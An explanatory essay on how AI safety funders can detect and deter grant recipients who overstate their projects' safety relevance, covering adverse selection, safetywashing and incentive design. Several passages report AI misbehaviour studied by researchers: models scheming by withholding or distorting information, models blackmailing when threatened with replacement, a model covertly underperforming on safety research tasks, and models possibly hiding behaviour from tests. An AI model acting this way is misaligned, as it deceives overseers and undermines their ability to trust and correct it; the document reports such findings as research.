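# Detecting and deterring misrepresented safety claims in funded AI safety research

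## Who pays for AI safety research and what they cannot see

AI safety research aims to keep advanced AI systems from doing serious harm. AI companies do some of it in-house and pay for it from their revenue. Much of the rest depends on grants from foundations, private donors and governments, who get no product in return. These funders want to reduce the risk of disaster, but they can rarely observe directly whether a project does so, and most of what they know about it comes from the researchers who want the money. A researcher can therefore describe a project as more useful for safety than the evidence supports, and the funder may never find out.

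These funders want to prevent an existential catastrophe, meaning human extinction or a permanent and drastic loss of humanity's prospects. Advanced AI could cause one if people lost control of systems more capable than themselves, or if someone used such systems to build, for example, a new pathogen. Donors need not think this likely to fund work that reduces the risk. Alexander Berger, who runs the largest funder in the field, described the original reasoning to Smith (2026), in *Coefficient Giving’s CEO on Silicon Valley $40 billion philanthropy boom*, as "a low probability, but a really big outcome". Shapira (2026), in *URGENT — Someone Is Funding YOU To Help Lower P(Doom) Right Now!*, quotes the blunter view of Jaan Tallinn, a founding engineer of Skype and another large donor, that everyone under sixty is personally at risk. Governments have more mixed reasons. The British Department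 for Science, Innovation & Technology's release *OpenAI and Microsoft join UK’s international coalition to safeguard AI development* mentions both systems that people could not control and the need for public trust before AI can be used in hospitals and offices.

### Funders and recipients

Coefficient Giving, known until late 2025 as Open Philanthropy, is by far the largest funder of AI safety research. Most of its money comes from the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna. 80,000 Hours, a careers charity that Coefficient supports, reports in its guide *Grantmaking for AI safety* that donors gave about $9 million in total to AI safety in 2017. In 2025 Coefficient alone gave over $400 million, and it planned to spend over $1 billion in 2026.

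These totals are less certain than they look. The foundation's own update, Coefficient Giving's *We’re Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* (2026), gives $168 million for 2024 and $351 million for 2025, counting technical research, security and training new people. The higher 2025 total, which Coefficient shared privately with 80,000 Hours, may also cover policy work. The 2017 total can hardly include the $30 million that Tuna and Moskovitz put into OpenAI that year, according to Forbes India's *Change agents*. OpenAI was then a nonprofit laboratory with safety as its declared focus. It is now one of the largest AI developers, and people can reasonably disagree about whether to count that gift as safety funding.

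Tallinn gives mainly through the Survival and Flourishing Fund. He delegates much of the judging to a panel of "recommenders", of whom there were twelve in 2025. Each recommender estimates how much good additional money would do at each applicant organisation and enters the estimates into a program. Tallinn enters how much he wants to defer to each recommender, and the program uses these inputs to propose grants, which he can adjust. The fund's *SFF-2025 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* (2025) lists $34.33 million in recommended grants, about $29 million of it for AI according to *SFF 2025 funding by cause area* (2025).

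The Long-Term Future Fund made small grants to individuals and new projects. Its parent organisation, EA Funds, counts more than 820 grants since 2017 worth just under $35 million, or about $43,000 each on average. The fund's managers announced in August 2026 that they were closing it. They chose not to pass the name to a new team because, as *Closing the LTFF* explains, the fund's record mostly reflected the judgement of particular people. EA Funds has started a successor, the Transformative AI Fund, which has its own staff and has to earn its own reputation.

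AI companies and their foundations now also fund outside research. The OpenAI Foundation, a nonprofit whose stake in OpenAI is worth around $130 billion, gave away $7.6 million in total in 2024 and promised in March 2026 to give at least $1 billion within the year. Observer's *Bret Taylor Leads OpenAI Foundation’s $1B Drive for A.I. Safety and Health* (2026) reports that this sum also covers medicine, jobs and community programmes, and *AI safety funder bulletin* (2026) gives a rough estimate of $250 million for safety. 80,000 Hours cites Nan Ransohoff of the payments company Stripe, who expects the foundation and Anthropic's staff to give $37 billion to $100 billion a year to all causes once OpenAI and Anthropic go public.

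Many recipients are university groups. Others are nonprofits such as Redwood Research, which designs safeguards meant to hold even when an AI system works against them, and Epoch AI, which publishes data on AI progress. Some are single researchers, and a few are companies. Coefficient Giving's *AI Safety and Security Need More Funders* (2025) mentions Theorem, a start-up that builds tools for checking AI-written code and was previously a research nonprofit. Grants run from about $5,000, the bottom of the Long-Term Future Fund's range, to the $160 million that Coefficient gave in 2026 to Resolution, a new organisation for research on alignment, the part of AI safety concerned with making systems do what people intend.

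### Sixty grants from 800 applications

The Alignment Project, run by the UK government's AI Security Institute, shows unusually clearly how a funder chooses what to fund. It started in July 2025 with over £15 million from several governments, charities and companies. When it announced its first grants in February 2026, it had £27 million, including £5.6 million from OpenAI. Business Today's *OpenAI commits $7.5 million to independent AI alignment research fund* reports that grants are typically £50,000 to £1 million, and that OpenAI says its money has no influence on the selection.

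The AI Security Institute received more than 800 applications from 466 institutions in 42 countries, according to its *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research*. Staff first assessed every application for relevance, feasibility, innovation, actionability and the team's ability, and shortlisted 101. They then worked with the shortlisted applicants on their budgets, plans and theory of change (the steps by which the research should lead to safer AI). Expert reviewers and a moderation board read the full proposals and selected 60 for funding.

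The staff made the cut from 800 to 101 using short applications, from which they had to judge relevance to safety and four other things. Reviewers later read proposals in more depth, after the funder's own people had helped improve them. Such coaching makes a good project better, but it can also make a weak project's account of its relevance more persuasive, and the reviewers would have had trouble telling which had happened.

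### The life of a grant

Many grants begin with a call for proposals, a public notice of what a funder wants to support. Astralis Foundation's *Middle Powers and Transformative AI* (2026), a call for work on what countries other than the United States and China can do about AI, offered around $10 million, with a first application that should take under an hour and a final decision within eight weeks. Other grants begin when a grantmaker, someone who finds and investigates projects for a funder, approaches a promising researcher. Either way, the researcher knows what the funder hopes to support, but the funder does not know what the researcher would have worked on anyway.

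The applicant then submits an application with a plan, a budget and a theory of change. The applicant knows which early results were discouraging, how many colleagues doubt the theory of change, and whether the method would also make AI systems more capable in general, but can leave all of this off the form. Lightcone Commons, a platform where several donors share the work of judging applications, tells prospective donors that applicants have an incentive to pitch themselves aggressively and that few signs of a good grant are hard to fake.

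When they investigate applications, AI safety grantmakers rely on rules of thumb, gut feeling, conversations with peers and how similar grants turned out, according to 80,000 Hours. They rely less on the cost-effectiveness estimates common elsewhere in philanthropy. Since applicants may give a skewed account, grantmakers also ask former colleagues and neutral experts. But a small number of grantmakers handle a large amount of money. At Coefficient Giving, a typical grant now needs active approval from only one person besides its investigator, and the foundation approved $10 million for a mathematicians' institute 12 days after the first conversation. Zvi Mowshowitz, a recommender for the Survival and Flourishing Fund, writes in *The Big Nonprofits Post 2025* (Zvi, 2025) that he worked well over the required hours and still found it impossible to investigate every promising application seriously.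 Applicants know which former colleague would give a discouraging answer, and a grantmaker may not ask that person.

Resolution's *Announcing our $160M grant from Coefficient Giving* describes the terms of the largest AI safety grant the foundation has made. The base is $108 million, and another $52 million depends on Resolution's success in hiring and its need for computing power. An outsider can check how many people Resolution has hired, but that number doesn't measure whether the research lowers the risk, and it is hard to think of a condition that would. Many other grants don't restrict how the money is used. Nearly every entry in the Survival and Flourishing Fund's 2025 list is for "general support", so the recipient decides which of its projects the money will pay for, and only the recipient knows this in advance.

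During a project, a grantmaker may speak to a recipient every other week or only once a year. The funder knows only what is in the report and what the researchers tell it when asked, so it may not learn how they spent their time, which experiments they ran but left out of the report, or when a line of work stopped looking promising.

A funder can act on what it has learned when it decides whether to renew a grant. Coefficient gave Redwood Research $36 million in November 2025, and in 2026 its grantmakers recommended more than $70 million over two further years. Epoch AI's renewal, $68 million over three years, was more than double what Coefficient had given it in the previous four years. By the time of renewal, a funder can read the papers, try the software and ask other researchers about the work. The recipient still knows better than the funder whether its results would hold up under a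 harder test, and its staff's salaries now depend on the answer.

### Hidden quality and hidden effort

Economists call this situation a principal-agent problem. A principal pays an agent to act on its behalf, but their interests only partly coincide, and the agent knows or does things that the principal cannot easily observe. Here the funder is the principal and the recipient is the agent. When a fund gives away other people's money, the same problem arises between the donors and the fund, because the donors cannot see how carefully the fund's grantmakers examined recipients.

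Before the award, the problem takes the form of adverse selection. Applicants know the quality of their own projects and the funder does not, so an offer pitched at the average project is most attractive to people whose projects are worse than that. For example, a team that privately expects its method to fail on larger AI models applies alongside a team with good reason to expect success, and the two proposals read alike. Strong applicants also tend to have somewhere else to go. A grantmaker at Coefficient told 80,000 Hours of two researchers leaving a major laboratory whose new organisation would probably not have come about if the foundation had moved more slowly, because both had other offers. (80,000 Hours itself uses "adverse selection" more narrowly, for proposals that are still looking for money because other funders had good reasons to pass.)

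Moral hazard arises after the award, when the recipient has the money, the funder cannot see the recipient's effort, and the funder bears most of the loss from wasted work. For example, a laboratory with a grant to study deception by AI models might spend most of the computing budget on raising its own model's test scores, but write its report about the deception study.

Both problems can arise without anyone lying, because people sincerely overrate their own ideas and research plans change for good reasons. Funders and researchers also share much more interest in the outcome than, say, a householder and a builder, since many researchers took up this work because they fear the same catastrophe as the funder. Resolution pays well above nonprofit norms but cannot match the shares that leading AI companies offer, so some of its staff are probably giving up money to be there. That is decent evidence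 that they share the funder's aims, but weaker evidence that a given project will work, which the funder also needs to know.

### Paying for something not to happen

Philanthropists face hidden quality and hidden effort in every field, but in some fields measurement solves much of the problem. The Against Malaria Foundation, which Coefficient also supports, had funded about 474 million mosquito nets when it published *Coefficient Giving commits future equity from its AI and biosecurity investments* (2026). A sceptical donor can have someone count the nets, visit villages to see whether they hang over beds, and compare malaria cases with those in places without nets. For work of this kind, Coefficient can require each dollar to do at least 2,000 times as much good as a dollar given to someone earning $50,000 a year. 80,000 Hours notes that Coefficient does not apply that multiplier to AI safety.

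Funders of AI safety research pay to prevent a catastrophe, but the absence of a catastrophe is very weak evidence that any particular work prevented it. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a research programme would cut the chance of catastrophe over ten years from 10 per cent to 9 per cent if it works, and leave it at 10 per cent if it does not. The probability of ten years without a catastrophe is then 0.91 if the programme works and 0.90 if it does not. A funder who initially thought the programme had a 50 per cent probability of working should, after those ten years, raise that probability to 0.91 ÷ (0.91 + 0.90), or about 50.3 per cent. A single grant would usually change the risk by far less than a percentage point, so the funder would learn even less. A catastrophe, if the funder survived it, would be stronger evidence, but it would still lower the probability only to 0.09 ÷ (0.09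 + 0.10), or about 47.4 per cent.

Funders also can't learn much about a grantee's honesty from a project's visible failure. EA Funds expects most early-stage grants to return little or nothing, and a few large successes to make up for the rest. If that is right, an honest but risky project will usually end the same way as one with no substance, and a funder who punished every failure would mostly punish honest grantees.

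Funders therefore have to rely on intermediate signs of progress. Coefficient Giving counts among its successes Cybench, a test of hacking ability that evaluators now run on new models before release, and MATS, a training programme that reports that 80 per cent of its alumni work in AI safety and security. These are real, checkable results, but it takes a further argument to show that they lower the risk of catastrophe, and the grant recipient often supplies that argument.

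Sometimes people can dispute even whether a project will make AI more or less safe. One of the 60 Alignment Project grants went to Eva Silverstein and Surya Ganguli at Stanford, who study a training method whose behaviour follows a known probability distribution. The AI Security Institute hopes that more predictable training will make it easier to steer AI models towards safe behaviour. In its project description, the institute also states that the researchers plan to test whether a related technical change makes training faster and improves performance. Developers would welcome those gains whether or not they made AI safer, so a funder could know every detail of the plan and still be unsure how much the work would improve safety.

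## What counts as misrepresenting safety relevance

To judge whether a recipient has exaggerated a project's value for safety, we first need to say what that value is. In *What Is AI Safety?*, Harding and Kirk-Giannini (2025) examine a simple account on which a project counts as AI safety research if it aims to prevent or reduce harm from AI. This account would be adequate for a university deciding which papers belong in a course. It is less useful to a funder who wants to prevent an existential catastrophe, because researchers can sincerely aim to reduce the risk without changing it. The funder wants to know how much the grant would reduce the risk.

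### Safety relevance as a difference

Let R₀ be the probability of an existential catastrophe from AI if the funder does not make a grant, and R₁ the probability if it does. The safety relevance of the grant is

S = R₀ − R₁.

The grant lowers the risk if S is positive and raises it if S is negative. Both probabilities are estimates from the evidence available when the funder decides, so a grant that was expected to lower the risk was still safety-relevant even if it later fails.

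A project can be sound science, carry the safety label and still have an S close to zero. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a new method for testing AI models would lower the risk by 10 in a million if nobody else were going to develop it. If there is a 90 per cent chance that an AI company would have developed the same method at about the same time, the grant lowers the risk by only 1 in a million. Now suppose the method also helps companies build more capable models sooner, which adds 9 in a million to the risk. The method's net benefit is then 1 in a million, and the grant is worth a tenth of that. In general,

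S = (1 − q)(b − h),

where b is the reduction in risk from the results, h is the increase from capability spillovers (gains in general AI ability that come out of safety work), and q is the probability that someone else would have done the same work anyway. The factor 1 − q applies to the harm as well as the benefit, because a company that did the work itself would have produced the same spillovers. A more modest project that lowers the risk by 4 in a million, has no spillovers and interests no company would be worth 40 times as much as the testing method.

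The formula leaves out some effects. For example, if a grant pays for work that a company would have done anyway, the company can move its own staff to something else, possibly to making its models more capable, and S could then be negative.

In *Safeguarding the safeguards*, Guest, Aird and Ó hÉigeartaigh (2023) advise governments and foundations to fund work that reduces risk a lot relative to how much it makes AI systems more useful. One of their examples is research that deliberately creates small-scale versions of dangerous behaviour to study them. They expect AI companies to underspend on preventing large-scale harm because competition pushes companies towards useful products, usefulness is easier to observe than safety, and a company would bear only part of the harm from a catastrophe. They report that some of their reviewers disagreed with their examples, so even specialists who accept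 the principle can rank projects differently.

Safety research can spill over into capabilities in several ways. A safer model may be a better product, and its developer can spend the extra revenue on training the next one. A safer model may also be more useful to the people who build AI systems. Some safety findings help directly with design. For example, researchers who built a model that could handle longer texts credited earlier work on interpretability, the study of how a model computes its answers. Guest and colleagues, who cite this case, doubt that such accidental insights matter much, since so many people are already trying to make AI more capable.

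Safety work can also raise the risk without any spillover. It can make a dangerous system just safe enough for its developer to release, but still dangerous enough that the release leaves the public worse off.

Nobody can calculate S precisely for a real grant, but the definition is still useful because it shows which facts a funder needs, such as whether a company was already planning the same work and whether the method improved general performance.

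### When the recipient knows more

A recipient misrepresents a project's safety relevance when what it says or leaves out gives the funder a more favourable view than the recipient's own evidence supports. The test is whether knowing what the recipient knows would lower the funder's view of the project enough to affect the decision. Smaller effects don't count, because an application that takes under an hour can't include everything.

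| Form | Invented example | What the recipient knows |
|---|---|---|
| Invented results | A team reports 200 experiments after running 40 | The other 160 never took place |
| Overstated results | A team reports the three models on which its safeguard worked | The safeguard failed on five others |
| Relabelling | A group describes its existing plan for faster training as research on controllable AI | It would have done the same work without the grant |
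| Concealed spillovers | A team publishes a way to detect deception and leaves out a side effect | The method also makes models much better at programming |
| Money spent on other work | A nonprofit uses a grant for safety tests to pay staff who are building a commercial product | Where the staff's hours went |

Invented results are the most blatant of these and often the easiest to check. The manager of the Corrigibility Research Fund, which supports research on AI systems that willingly accept correction, describes an example in *How I'm evaluating corrigibility grant applications*. The manager received over 100 applications and asked Claude, an AI model, for a second opinion on most of them. Claude sometimes downloaded an applicant's software and counted it in the applicant's favour when the number of tests matched the application. The manager was not worried about that kind of fraud.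 A greater worry was that some applicants had told an AI agent to find them money, and that the agent had then squeezed an existing project into the fund's theme. In such an application every number can be correct and the relabelling still succeeds. (The manager also expects many applicants to lie outright, but this is a working assumption and not a count of proven lies.)

Spending a grant on different work is a problem only if the funder had reason to expect the money to be used otherwise. A recipient of a general support grant can start a new project without misleading anyone. But a recipient misleads the funder if it wins a grant by promising one project when it has already decided to spend the money on another.

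A researcher who has told a funder everything, including the discouraging results, may still think the project is more promising than the funder does. This is honest disagreement, not misrepresentation, even if the researcher is wrong. People can also disagree about what "safety" means. A researcher who works on stopping chatbots from producing hateful answers, and who finds the arguments about extinction weak, can reasonably call this work AI safety. But the same researcher would mislead a funder by claiming to expect the work to reduce the risk of extinction.

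Self-deception is harder to classify because the test depends on what researchers disclosed, not what they believe. A researcher who has talked herself into an implausible theory but shows the funder all her evidence has misrepresented nothing. But if she sincerely dismisses five failed experiments as flukes and leaves them out, she has misrepresented the project without lying. The funder is missing the same information as if she had lied, although most people would blame her less. Researchers can also protect a belief by never running the experiment most likely to refute it. They still know they haven't run it, and a funder would usually want to know that too.

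Research plans often change, and a recipient often can't predict which line of work will fail. A team that drops a failing method in March and tells its funder in April has done nothing wrong. If the team instead keeps describing the old plan as current until the renewal in December, it has been misrepresenting the project for most of the year.

### Two meanings of safetywashing

People in the field often call exaggerated safety claims "safetywashing", but they use the word in two ways. The older use dates from 2022 and is modelled on "greenwashing", a term for misleading environmental publicity. It describes companies and projects that present themselves as more concerned with safety than they are. For example, a company might publicise a small safety team that has no say over its products, or fund safety-themed research that has little chance of reducing risk.

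In *Safetywashing*, Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024) define the term as misrepresenting capability gains as safety gains. They compared the scores of dozens of models and found that many supposed measures of safety rise with general ability. A developer could therefore report a higher "safety" score by training a larger model, without doing any work specific to safety. The paper names three causes of safetywashing: treating anything by a well-known safety team as safety research, companies' public relations, and researchers' wish to appeal to grantmakers.

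The powerless safety team is safetywashing in the older sense but not the newer one, because there is no capability gain to present as a safety gain. An academic who sincerely reports that a larger model is more truthful may be safetywashing in the newer sense, by presenting a capability gain as a safety gain, but not in the older sense, because she is not running a publicity campaign.

Neither meaning is the same as misrepresentation to a funder. Companies can aim their publicity at customers or regulators and tell their funders the truth. A researcher can use a poor measure of safety and fully explain its weaknesses. Neither meaning covers a project that improves only safety but that a company was about to do anyway. Ren and colleagues come close to this case. They argue that if a safety property improves as models become more capable, developers will probably get the improvement without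 special effort, so safety researchers should work on problems that will remain. In terms of the formula, a close link between safety scores and capability is evidence that q is high.

Calling work "safetywashing" can also do damage. Environmental groups can measure a company's carbon emissions, but researchers have no agreed measure of progress towards safe advanced AI, so someone who dislikes a rival's approach can call it safetywashing without showing that the rival hid anything. If the charge depended on what the rival knew and didn't disclose, the accuser would at least have to prove concealment.

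### The projection problem

Some critics within the field think funders often pay for ordinary product safety as if it addressed existential risk. In a 2026 version of the argument, this is called the projection problem, because researchers project fears about superintelligent AI (AI far more capable than people) onto today's language models.

1. The main reason for giving philanthropic money to AI safety is the risk from superintelligent AI.
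2. Nobody can experiment on superintelligent AI yet, so researchers look for the same dangers in present models.
3. Present models lack the stable goals and long-term planning that make those dangers serious. When a model deceives someone in an experiment, this mostly shows that it can reason its way through the scenario it was given and that its training is brittle.
4. The useful part of such research is testing, attacking and monitoring present models, which any company has to do before it can sell them.
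5. Companies therefore have a commercial reason to pay for this work, and grants add little. Safer products may even spread faster and bring in more money for building more capable AI.

The critics conclude that much of this research should not get money meant for reducing existential risk. They do not accuse the researchers of lying, and they agree that somebody should work on product safety.

The third premise has held up worst. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (July 2026) described a model designed to work on difficult problems for long periods. The model's persistence gave it more opportunities to take unwanted actions, and staff who used it saw failures that the company's earlier tests had missed. OpenAI paused access, built new tests from the failures, and added monitoring of the model's whole course of action before restoring limited access. This is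 a good example of learning about later models from present ones. But OpenAI did the work itself, as the fourth premise implies, and the older tests were not good enough for the newer model.

Researchers can also design experiments with later models in mind. In 2025 OpenAI and Apollo Research, an organisation that tests AI models for deception, built simulated situations to study whether models scheme, meaning that they secretly pursue their own aims. They measured how often models deliberately withheld or distorted information that mattered to the task, and found this behaviour in leading models from several companies. OpenAI studied scheming early because it expected the potential for harm to grow as people gave AI systems longer and more consequential tasks.

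It is unclear how much such experiments reveal about superintelligent AI. *AI safety seems hard to measure* lists four reasons why apparent success can mislead, and names one after Lance Armstrong, the cyclist who passed drug tests for years while doping. A model that passes a safety test may be safe or may be good at hiding what it does. More capable models would presumably be better at hiding, so an honest researcher could show that a method works on current models and still be wrong about later ones.

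The strongest form of the argument is about who else would pay for the research. The manager of the Corrigibility Research Fund already considers something similar, and is "moderately averse" to funding research that a company such as Anthropic would be eager to hire someone to do. A grantmaker can easily ask whether someone else would pay, but a yes isn't decisive, because a company may do the research and keep the results to itself, particularly if they are embarrassing. An outside group that publishes the results could still make a large difference, so q should be the probability that someone else would have done the work and shared it.

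Recipients have not necessarily misled anyone, even if the critics are right about the value of this research. Coefficient Giving's *TAIS RFP research areas*, a list of the technical work it wants to support, asks researchers to look for situations in which current language models competently act against their developers' specifications. A recipient who does this has delivered what the funder asked for. If the work turns out to have little to do with existential risk, the funder made the mistake, knowing what it was funding. A recipient would be misleading the funder if, for example, a company had already agreed to pay for the same tests and the recipient left that out.

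### Training from human feedback

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) is one of the most successful ideas in AI safety and one of the hardest to classify. People compare a model's answers, and developers use the comparisons to train the model to give answers people prefer. Guest and colleagues point out that developers have used RLHF to make models better at summarising text and more likely to refuse harmful requests. It also made GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model in 2023, more useful to paying customers, which gave OpenAI more money to train the next model.

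Reinforcement learning from human feedback can make a model more or less open to misuse, depending on what people reward. OpenAI first trained GPT-4 to be as helpful as possible, and only then to be harmless. A tester who used the early version found that it tried to satisfy any request, however dangerous. OpenAI never suggested that it meant to release that version.

Ren and colleagues also give reason for doubt, because they found that scores on two popular tests of how well models satisfy human preferences largely track general capability. Defenders of RLHF can reply that researchers need it as a building block for more sophisticated safety methods, so its main benefit may come later. Both views could be right. An early grant for RLHF might have had a large b, because later methods depended on it, and a large h, because it helped make chatbots profitable. By 2023 companies had good reason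 to pay for further improvements themselves, so q was high and a new grant for similar work would probably have done little.

None of this makes the research a misrepresentation. If the researchers told funders that the method would also make models more useful, the funders could weigh that for themselves. A researcher who knew that a customer wanted the method for a product but described it to a funder purely as protection against catastrophe would be misrepresenting it.

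### A fellowship with a safety label

Anthropic, which develops Claude, runs a fellowship that pays people to do research for several months with guidance from its staff. At launch, Anthropic presented the programme as a way to bring more people into AI safety research, and some projects fit that description well. Anthropic later reported that fellows had studied how models respond to the threat of replacement, sometimes with blackmail, and how one model can pass harmful traits to another through data that looks unrelated to those traits.

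In 2025 a critic argued in an online discussion that two papers from one round were not really about safety. One showed that models sometimes do worse on a problem when they reason about it for longer. It included a safety test, but it mostly dealt with other tasks. The other presented a way to train models without human-labelled answers, which the critic thought would mainly make models more capable. Its evidence for better behaviour included a test of common misconceptions, which a model can pass by knowing more, and a set of mostly harmless instructions, which barely test whether it would refuse harmful ones.

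Defenders replied that the training method could help people supervise AI on tasks too hard for them to check. The critic objected that the method rewards answers for being consistent with one another, and a model with bad aims can be consistent too. Another defender accepted that one project in six had ended up mostly outside safety and that one more served safety and other purposes. Research often drifts from its original plan, and it would be odd to forbid fellows to publish what they found.

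The participants also argued about motives. Some thought that "safetywashing" accused the researchers of bad faith, while others said that people can follow a company's financial interests without noticing. An outsider can't easily settle that, but can still ask who knew what. Anthropic was paying for the research and knew what the projects were, so nobody had misled the funder. Fellows who joined to work on safety and found themselves on something else would have more reason to complain. The label was misleading if their mentors expected this from the start, but not if the plan changed because a safety project produced a different result.

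The label has also varied. The University of Chicago's student notice *Anthropic Fellows Program* describes the programme's aim as fostering "AI research and engineering talent", although the programme also offers contact with safety and security researchers. A donor asked to support a similar programme would need to know which description was accurate.

### The 2017 grant to OpenAI

Coefficient Giving's early grant to OpenAI shows that a funder can describe a grant honestly even when most of the work it supports is not safety research. The foundation, then called Open Philanthropy, gave $30 million over three years, and its executive director, Holden Karnofsky, joined OpenAI's board. Open Philanthropy's *OpenAI general support* (2017) states openly that most of OpenAI's work at the time was on advancing the state of the art in AI. The foundation expected most of the benefit to come from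 its influence on OpenAI's approach to safety and governance, and it foresaw possible disagreements with OpenAI's leaders.

OpenAI had originally asked about money for safety research, and Open Philanthropy proposed this larger partnership instead. The foundation also knew OpenAI unusually well. Karnofsky shared a house with two OpenAI researchers who advised the foundation, Dario Amodei and Paul Christiano, and was engaged to Amodei's sister. The foundation disclosed all of this. These ties would have narrowed the gap between what OpenAI and the foundation knew, but they may also have made it harder for the foundation to judge OpenAI impartially.

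OpenAI created a for-profit arm in 2019, and Elon Musk, another early donor, later sued over the change. Showing misrepresentation to Open Philanthropy would require evidence that OpenAI's leaders knew in 2017 of plans or doubts that they kept from the foundation. The later change is not enough, since organisations change course for unforeseen reasons.

Whether the grant lowered the risk is a separate question that depends on what OpenAI would have done without the money. In the forum discussion *What happened to the OpenPhil OpenAI board seat*, one participant, who had looked back at messages from around 2016 and spoken with Karnofsky, saw effectively no chance that OpenAI would have failed to start without the grant. More probably, OpenAI would have run short of money sooner and created its for-profit arm earlier, or its other donors would have given more.

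Another participant thought the money could have mattered more, and compared AI research to drawing balls from an urn. Each draw costs $1 million and has, say, a 1 per cent chance of producing an impressive model that attracts investors. With only $30 million, OpenAI would have had about a 26 per cent chance (1 − 0.99³⁰) of at least one success. But its original donors had spoken of giving up to $1 billion. If OpenAI could have drawn on all of that, it would almost certainly have succeeded anyway, and another $30 million would have raised its chances by less than a hundredth of a percentage point. The first participant rejected the comparison because investors also back AI laboratories that have a good story and smaller results.

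On the first participant's account, the grant may have slightly delayed OpenAI's turn to commercial investors and given someone concerned about safety a seat on the board. If the urn is closer to the truth and the other donors' money was less certain, the grant may have helped speed up the development of more capable AI. S could therefore be positive or negative, and the foundation would not have known which even if OpenAI had been more candid in 2017.

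### Honest reports of bad work

A recipient can also report a false result without knowing it. In *GPT-6 Astra Covertly Underperforms on Safety Research Tasks*, Zvi Mowshowitz quotes OpenAI's November 2026 finding that one of its models sometimes did worse work on safety research without telling the people who asked for it. A researcher who relied on such a model and reported in good faith that a promising method had failed would not be misrepresenting anything, unless she had seen signs of the problem and left them out of her report.

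## How the incentives of recipients and funders shape what is called safety research

A researcher who hears that a funder wants to pay for AI safety can change the project or only its description. A group that has spent three years making language models faster has code, students and half-finished papers on that subject, and would have to drop much of this to study, say, whether models hide their abilities from testers. Describing its existing work as safety research takes a few days of writing and may win the same grant.

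A group seeking funding can gain more by relabelling its existing work as safety research than by describing it plainly or moving to a safety project. In an example with invented figures, a group applies for $500,000. If it describes its existing work plainly, it has a 5 per cent chance of getting the money, so the application is worth $25,000 on average. Relabelling the work raises the chance to 20 per cent and costs $3,000 of staff time, for an average gain of $97,000. Moving to a safety project raises the chance to 25 per cent because the proposal has more substance, but a successful application would then cost the group $150,000 in abandoned work and retraining. After the same $3,000 for writing, the average gain is $84,500.

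A funder can change this without catching every relabelled application. If closer reading cuts relabelled work's chance of success from 20 per cent to below 17.5 per cent, the group does better to change the project. The example leaves out the group's conscience and what it might lose if the funder found out later, both of which also favour changing the project.

Funders have good reasons to make applying easy, but this also makes relabelling easy. Open Philanthropy's *Request for Proposals* (2025), a call for technical AI safety research, initially asked for only 300 words and encouraged people to apply even if they were unsure whether they would accept a grant. A fuller plan and a short video call would probably be enough for a small grant. AI agents can now do the rewriting needed to relabel a project, and the manager of the Corrigibility Research Fund suspects some already have.

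Open Philanthropy also invited people who had barely thought about its topics to apply, because it had seen many researchers move into safety and do useful work. In an application, a researcher who is really moving into safety looks much like one who is relabelling existing work, since both have a record in another subject and a new paragraph about catastrophic risk. A funder that rejected all such applicants would lose many of the people it hoped to attract, but it gets almost nothing for its money when it funds a relabeller.

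### Rewarding what the funder can see

After the award, a recipient still has to decide how to spend its time. *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses* (Holmstrom and Milgrom, 1991) models an agent with several tasks, only some of which the principal can measure. In its opening example, teachers who are paid for their pupils' scores on standard tests may spend more time on the basic skills tested and less on curiosity, creative thinking and clear expression, which the tests miss. One teacher in South Carolina went further in 1989 and gave her pupils the answers to a state test to improve her own performance rating.

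The argument is clearest in their example of a builder who renovates a house. He divides his time between careful work, t₁, which the owner cannot measure, and finishing on schedule, t₂, which she can. She pays him a fixed sum plus a bonus for punctuality at rate α. He doesn't mind working up to a point, so even without a bonus he will work some number of hours, T, and divide them as the owner asks. The job is worth B(t₁, t₂) to her, and B is zero if t₁ is zero, because she has no use for a punctual but careless renovation.

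- If α is zero, the builder works T hours and splits them as the owner asks, so she gets a job of some value.
- If α is positive, an hour spent on punctuality earns him money and an hour of care earns him nothing. He puts all his time into punctuality, and the job is worthless.
- If α is negative, so that punctuality costs him money, he ignores the schedule and works fewer hours in total.

The owner should therefore pay a fixed fee, even though she can measure punctuality and the builder would respond strongly to a bonus.

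An AI safety group can write a striking paper about a chatbot that threatens someone in a staged test, or it can spend the same months checking whether earlier findings hold up or building a monitor that a company could rely on. Suppose a week spent on striking papers is worth 1 unit to the funder and a week spent on either alternative is worth 3. A group that splits 48 weeks evenly between papers and the other work produces 24 + 72 = 96 units. If the group expects the funder to base its grant renewal on these papers, it may spend all 48 weeks on them and produce 48 units. The funder then gets half as much value but sees twice as many papers, and may conclude that the group has improved.

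Nobody in this example has lied. But a group that chose its projects for their appeal still has to explain why they matter for safety, and it has an incentive to describe their relevance generously.

Most research grants already look like the fixed fee in the builder's case. The bonus comes later, when the recipient applies for a renewal or its researchers look for jobs. A funder who stopped caring about papers would remove only part of that bonus, because universities and AI companies would still hire people with impressive papers.

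The result also depends on how the tasks affect each other. In the teaching example, the best bonus for measured work has the same sign as

B₁ − B₂ × C₁₂ / C₂₂.

B₁ is the value of a little more measured work, and B₂ is the value of a little more unmeasured work. C₁₂ is how much harder one kind of work becomes when the agent does more of the other, and C₂₂ is how much harder unmeasured work becomes as the agent does more of it. If the two kinds compete for the agent's time, C₁₂ is positive and the bonus for measured work should be small or even negative. If they help each other, C₁₂ is negative and rewarding measured work also encourages unmeasured work. For example, a team that has built a good tool for testing models may find papers easier to write, so a funder could reward its papers without doing much harm.

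Holmstrom and Milgrom also recommend giving the easily measured tasks to one worker and the rest to another. A funder could pay one team by results to run standard tests and pay another a fixed sum for open-ended research, so that neither team would have to choose between the two kinds of work.

### What AI companies have reason to study

AI companies' choices also affect what people call safety research. *Mapping Technical Safety Research at AI Companies* (Delaney, Guest and Williams, 2024) sorted 80 safety papers that Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI published between January 2022 and July 2024. Of these, 31 were on improving the human feedback that developers use in training, 19 on interpretability, 10 on making models behave well on unusual inputs, and 9 on testing for dangerous abilities. Only one built simple examples of AI deception to study, and none addressed the dangers of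 AI systems interacting with one another or how to control systems that might work against their developers.

Delaney and colleagues then asked what a company would gain from each kind of research in reputation, regulatory compliance and product usefulness. By these criteria, companies have good reason to study training from human feedback, since it makes chatbots both less offensive and more helpful. The researchers expected companies to have much less reason to study deliberately deceptive models, interacting systems or designs that are safe from the start, and thought work in these areas might progress slowly without outside money.

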